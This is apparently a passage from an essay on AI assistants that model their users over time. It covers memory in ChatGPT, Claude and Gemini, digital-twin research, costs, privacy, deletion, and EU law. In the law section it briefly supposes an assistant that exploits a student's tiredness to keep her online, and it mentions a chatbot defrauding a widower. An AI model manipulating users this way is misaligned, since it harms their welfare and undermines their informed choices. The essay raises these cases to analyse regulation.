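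In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues tried to find out why. They interviewed 40 of the families and combined what they learned with a standard way of dividing up prediction error. Let Y be the outcome, X the information available, f(X) the best possible prediction from that information and g(X) the prediction that a system actually makes. The average squared error is then

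E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − f(X))²] + E[(f(X) − g(X))²].

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which remains however well the system uses its information. The second is the learning error, which a better method or more examples could reduce. The assistant with the mood counter has a total error of 0.32, of which 0.23 is irreducible error and 0.09 is learning error. A better program could remove the 0.09 by ignoring the exclamation marks, but it would need different information to reduce the error further.

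How much error is irreducible depends on the information available. If the assistant could tell whether the student was rested or strained, the irreducible error would fall from 0.23 to 0.18, which is the best argument for a persistent state. Missing information also limited predictions in the contest. The researchers had no records of anything that happened to the children between nine and fifteen, and a survey can leave out important facts even about the years it covers. An assistant that talks to someone every day and forecasts only that evening could avoid many of these gaps, but its learning error may be larger because it has to learn about one student from a few hundred evenings.

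The remaining 0.18 arises because the student in the example sometimes gives up when rested and sometimes perseveres when strained, for reasons that can't be predicted from her state or her past. Her brother may call, for instance, or she may have an idea in the shower. This error doesn't result from a missing component. If an assistant gives her an 80 per cent chance of rewriting on rested evenings and she doesn't rewrite on one in five of them, its forecasts are as good as its information allows.

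## What deployed assistants have and what the full list would demand

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all keep information about their users between conversations. Most of it is text, such as facts, preferences and past messages, which the software looks up when it seems relevant. None of the three companies describes this information as an estimate of the user's changing condition.

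### What three assistants remember

According to OpenAI's user guide *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate items, and a newer one continually updates a broader summary. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may omit details. A list of sources below an answer can show which chat or email contributed to it, but may not include everything that shaped the answer. Users can also tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, but this doesn't delete the original.

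Claude writes short topic files during a conversation and stores them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. An older version of the memory feature summarised the user's chats once a day. Users can read, edit and delete each topic. Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user changes the default setting, and it never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status.

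In November 2026, Google began rolling out a page where users can see what Gemini remembers about their background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. They can edit or delete these details and view the history of changes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the US, though Keverenge could open it with a free account outside the US.

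Gemini can also search a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and other Google data if the user connects them. According to Google's paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), one person's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (short pieces of text) that Gemini 3 can process at once. Gemini therefore picks out the items that seem relevant to each request.

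Venkatachary acknowledges the resulting errors, such as Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, or recommending the sequel to a book the user has returned. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example in which Gemini mistakes the cause of someone's behaviour. Hundreds of photos show a parent at a golf course, and Gemini concludes that the parent loves golf, when the parent actually goes because of a son who plays. Both explanations fit the photos, but they lead to different forecasts of what the parent will do if the son gives up golf.

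The companies explain their privacy controls in much more detail than their models of users. In their guides, they don't disclose how often a remembered detail is wrong, how much confidence the software assigns to each one, or whether it estimates anything like stress during a conversation. They also don't state the software's objective in selecting what to remember and bring up. Outsiders can test how well an assistant recalls facts, but they can't determine its objective from such tests.

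### Five kinds of system compared

The table rates a typical system of each kind on the four properties that Biswas and colleagues require.

| Kind of system | Persistent state | Explicit causal structure | Episodic memory | Welfare-aligned objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender with a profile | Partly: it updates a person's tastes after each click, but usually not her condition | No: it predicts clicks from earlier clicks | Partly: it logs the time of each click, but few circumstances | No: it usually maximises engagement |
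| Chat assistant with memory | Partly: it carries facts forward, but its maker describes no estimate of her condition | No: it has no diagram of her life that anyone can inspect | Partly: it can search old chats, but many of its memories are general facts | Unknown: its maker doesn't disclose what its memory aims at |
| Interview-based twin | No: it stays the same after the interview | No: it predicts answers from a transcript | Partly: the transcript includes stories from her life | No: it tries to match her answers |
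| Mobile health system that times its prompts | Partly: it checks whether she is driving or walking, but carries little forward | Partly: trials show what its prompts do on average | Yes, within its task: it records each prompt, the time and what followed | Partly: it promotes one part of her health, such as walking |
| Proposed personal world model | Yes, by design: it updates an uncertain estimate of her condition | Optional: only a stronger version answers causal questions | Yes, by design: it draws on a separate memory of past events | Yes, by design: a separate policy weighs her goals and wellbeing |

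Some of these ratings are debatable. The language model in a chat assistant may contain a lot of information about what generally causes stress, but the student can't inspect or edit how the model applies it to her. The mobile health system comes closest to meeting the full list among systems people have used, mainly because its task is so narrow. The personal world model has the best ratings because it is a design, and a designer can include a property without showing that it works.

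### Two systems that researchers have built

*LifeLong Digital Twin* (Jiang, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a person's health over a lifetime. It represents each event as e = (τ, c, x), where τ is the time the event happened or was observed, c is its category and x is its content. The categories range from diagnoses and sleep to relationships and air pollution. The system stores the recording date separately, so a quarrel in March that the student mentions only in April can still appear under March.

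Jiang and colleagues call the events recorded on one day a "Health State", but on Biswas's list this counts as an episodic memory, not a state. A day without records has no Health State, and if nobody has measured a person's blood pressure since May, the record doesn't include an estimate of what it is now. A language model has to work out the person's present condition from the whole record each time it makes a forecast.

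Jiang and colleagues tested the system on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Four language models predicted which of 25 diseases would first appear in a person's records within five years. Their average F1 score, which penalises both missed diagnoses and false alarms, was 0.422 in a reference condition and 0.504 with the dated history. Adding tools for interpreting evidence such as genetic risk scores and imaging reports raised it to 0.515, so most of the gain came with the history. But the paper doesn't specify what information the models had in the reference condition, so the dates and daily grouping may have mattered less than having more data.

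The improvement also came with more false alarms. In a related five-year test, GPT-6 Astra predicted 39.8 per cent of diagnoses in the reference condition and 63.3 per cent with the full system. Among people with no new diagnosis, the share with at least one false alarm rose from 64.7 to 86.8 per cent. Jiang and colleagues say they have not shown that the forecasts are clinically useful. They also point out that adding "stopped smoking" to a record and generating a new forecast would not show the effect of stopping.

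The second system is the prototype behind the imagined town of digital twins. Lin and colleagues estimate 22 characteristics from a user's conversations, including personality, loneliness and emotional state, and keep separate working, episodic and semantic memories. For numerical characteristics, a language model gives each new reading x a confidence c between 0 and 1. The system treats 1 − c as the reading's variance, with a minimum of 0.001, and updates its estimate μ as follows:

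1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + 1/σ²_reading

μ_new = σ²_new × (μ_old/σ²_old + x/σ²_reading).

This method suits stable traits better than moods. Suppose the initial variance is 1 and the system has made 100 readings, each with a confidence of 0.5. Another such reading will move the estimate only about 1 per cent of the way towards the new value, so a student who became lonely this week would still look much as she did last month. Lin and colleagues track current emotions with a separate monitor that uses recent emotional history. The method also depends heavily on the language model's confidence, because one reading with a confidence of 1 counts as much as 500 readings with a confidence of 0.5.

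In their tests, the system gave a set of possible values for each characteristic, aiming to include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time, and did so in 92.1 to 97.6 per cent of cases. Over conversations of 100 turns, the twins also kept to their assigned personalities better than language models with a fixed description did. These results concern inferring and acting out a personality, and don't show that a school counsellor's twin would give pupils the same advice she would.

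### What the full list would cost

Biswas and colleagues accept that their requirements raise hard problems of data, speed and the ethics of finding out what is good for users. Computing is probably the easiest part. Updating an estimate every hour means 8,760 updates a year. If each update required a language model to read 2,000 tokens at $1 per million, the cost would be about $18 per person per year. Rereading a million tokens of history each time would cost $8,760, so a company would have to store a compact estimate or retrieve only a little of the history.

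Collecting the right data is harder. Biswas and colleagues' own platform records tens of thousands of events per user on an active day, but none of them measures the body. Measuring it would require the student to wear a sensor at night and perhaps give saliva samples, and she might well take the sensor off on her worst nights.

Learning a causal structure for one person also requires experiments on that person. In the reminder example, detecting an effect of ten percentage points took about 750 evenings, with no reminder on half of them. If reminders do help that much, the student would finish her work on about 37 fewer days than if she had got a reminder every evening. She might accept that for reminders, but nobody should randomly withhold support from a user in a suicidal crisis, so the assistant would have to learn about the most serious situations in other ways.

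Welfare is the hardest to measure. Asking the student to rate her day might take ten seconds a day, or about an hour a year. But some of the most important outcomes, such as whether she is glad she stayed at university, appear only once and years later. The assistant could run hundreds of experiments on finished drafts, but almost none on how her life goes. It would have to rely on short-term signs of welfare, and somebody would need to check whether those signs predict the long-term outcomes.

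The student would also have to put effort into supervising the assistant. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring personal agents by U − λP, where U is the value of the result after computing costs, P is the work of supervising the agent and λ is the weight given to that work. A P of 1 means that supervising the agent takes as much effort as doing the task without it. An assistant that constantly asked about sleep, mood and motives might push P above 1. Wu and colleagues haven't tested the index, but it accounts for a drawback of checking every inference with the user.

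### Persistence against privacy

An assistant that keeps more information about someone for longer can usually model them better and also expose more about them. Consent is the usual way to resolve this conflict, but the student might agree to let an assistant remember her deadlines without wanting it to estimate her stress from her typing. A single "memory" switch doesn't let her allow one and refuse the other. Claude's separate setting for sensitive topics is better in this respect. When it is on, users see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, and turning it off removes what Claude has saved.

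Current safeguards also exclude much of what Biswas wants in a state. Claude doesn't save health information by default, and Woodward writes that Gemini is meant to avoid making assumptions about a user's health unless the user asks. A state estimate that includes sleep, stress and hormones consists largely of such assumptions. It can also reveal something the student never mentioned. A program could combine short nights, curt replies and abandoned essays, each unremarkable alone, into a guess that she is depressed.

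Some of the information is about people who never agreed to be included. Claude can remember the people in a user's life, and Google offers Gemini users "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". A good model of the student's evenings might include when her flatmate comes home drunk. The flatmate can't open the student's memory page to find or correct this. An assistant can also mistake another person's tastes for the user's. In an example from Venkatachary, Gemini wrongly infers that a user likes heavy metal because the user bought concert tickets for a brother.

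Deletion is complicated because one remark can leave traces in several places. Suppose the student regrets telling an assistant about a quarrel with her flatmate. If she deletes the chat in ChatGPT, a separate saved memory may remain, and OpenAI advises users to also check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Claude keeps memories from a deleted chat until the user deletes them separately, although in the older version the daily summary dropped information from deleted chats. In March 2026, Google told Gemini users to delete every chat containing the information and disconnect the app it came from.

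Training can spread the information further. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when a setting for improving its models is on. Google doesn't train Gemini directly on users' inboxes or photo libraries, but according to Venkatachary it does train on summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped answer their prompts. Deleting a memory doesn't undo training that has already used it.

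If the student deletes a curt reply, a simple explicit model with two hidden states and six probabilities can recalculate everything from her remaining messages almost instantly. Removing one message's influence from a large neural network is far harder.

### The law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, including to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It covers any information about an identifiable person. In a 2017 case that closely resembles the student's, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, and that the comments are also information about the examiner. Since the court counted opinions and assessments as personal data, an assistant's guess that the student is strained is almost certainly her personal data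 too.

| GDPR article | What it requires | What it means for the student's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Companies must collect only what a stated purpose needs, keep it accurate and not store it longer than necessary | The company can't keep every message just because it might be useful one day |
| 6 and 7 | Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, which people can withdraw | She must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it |
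| 9 | Using health data requires explicit consent or another listed exception | An estimate that reveals an illness needs stronger justification than a list of deadlines |
| 14 | Companies must normally inform people whose data they get from somebody else, with exceptions | The flatmate may have a right to know |
| 15 to 17 | People can see their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased | Her rights extend to conclusions about her as well as to what she typed |
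| 21 and 22 | People can object to some profiling and are protected from some fully automated decisions | A reminder is probably not serious enough for Article 22, but an automated expulsion would be |

In 2022, the same court ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. A company therefore can't safely assume that sleep records and message times fall outside the article just because they don't mention an illness.

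It is less clear what it means to correct an estimate. Suppose the assistant gave a 59 per cent chance that the student was strained, but she was rested. The estimate may still have been well calibrated, since students given a 59 per cent chance of being strained should turn out not to be 41 per cent of the time. But she can now supply better evidence, which would make it harder to justify using the old figure.

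Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation (Article 5(1)(b)). The first ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, whether or not the company intended the distortion. Since August 2025, fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

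These bans would probably cover a chatbot that carried out the fraud on the widower. They are less suited to the danger that Biswas and colleagues describe. An assistant that kept the student online by contacting her whenever she was tired would be exploiting a passing state that is not among the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). A regulator would have to show that the assistant used manipulative techniques and was likely to cause significant harm, which is difficult when the harm is half an hour of lost sleep a night.

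Article 5(1)(f) separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data. A university's assistant could therefore break the law by inferring stress from the rhythm of the student's typing, but the ban would not cover inferring it from what she writes.

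Neither law requires an assistant to promote its users' welfare or to model them accurately before it acts. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to both laws, including a narrower definition of personal data.

### Claiming less

Partial systems are defensible because they can be useful with less information about their users. A program that reminds the student about deadlines doesn't need to estimate her mood, so it doesn't have to create data about her mood that could leak. If regulators demanded all four properties from every personalised product, companies would have to collect more data about everyone, including people who want only a reminder.

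People may trust such a system more than the evidence justifies. Anthropic calls Claude with memory a "knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". Venkatachary writes that Gemini's new features mark a shift to AI that can "truly understand your personal context", then lists divorces and deaths in the family among the changes Gemini may miss. A list of limitations doesn't help users who see only the flattering description.

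Mistakes about a user also matter more as assistants do more on their own. Wu and colleagues describe several new products, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, that keep working between conversations and return to the user for important decisions. An outdated memory that once led to a bad restaurant suggestion could now lead an agent to plan the user's evening around that restaurant.

Claiming less for a partial system therefore makes it acceptable only if it also does less. A company can fairly call its assistant a note-taker, but then it shouldn't let the assistant decide when to lock the student's laptop.

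*Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge, 2026) describes a language model trained to imitate five people aged 77 to 83, chosen from about 70 because they had the most recorded conversations. Using one set of features, a classifier attributed 44.4 per cent of the twins' answers to the right person, compared with 51.0 per cent of the real answers and 21.5 per cent of answers from a model without this training. Guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time if each person had supplied the same number of answers. So the twins captured something individual about how each person talked.

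Hosseini and colleagues conclude that such twins can be a "reliable" tool for monitoring cognitive health, because another program estimated people's scores on a 30-point cognitive test about as well from the twins' answers as from the real ones, with average errors of roughly one point or less. But the study had only five people, so a program that recognised the speaker could do well by learning each person's usual score. More importantly, a twin's answers contain no new evidence about the person. If she began to decline last week, her twin would keep answering as before until somebody gave it new recordings.

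An honest claim would state what the system does, for whom it has worked, what it did better than and what nobody has tested. For the systems above, it might read as follows:

- **A chat assistant with memory:** "It keeps notes from your conversations and may use them in later answers. It can miss changes in your life, and the summary you see may be incomplete."
- **LifeLong Digital Twin:** "In UK Biobank data, language models using this system predicted more later diagnoses than in a reference condition. One of them also gave more false alarms. Nobody has tested whether the forecasts improve anyone's health."
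- **The twins of older adults:** "They imitate how five people talked in past interviews. They cannot detect a change that has happened since."

The company behind the student's assistant could publish measurements like those Biswas and colleagues suggest for auditing a system, including how well calibrated its forecasts are within a day and how much the effect of a prompt depends on its timing. If the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.19, against 0.23 for using each student's own average, the company could claim to track something that changes within a person. It would need to run a trial of the timing before claiming to know when a student should see a harsh comment, and it would also need to measure her welfare before claiming that the timing is good for her.
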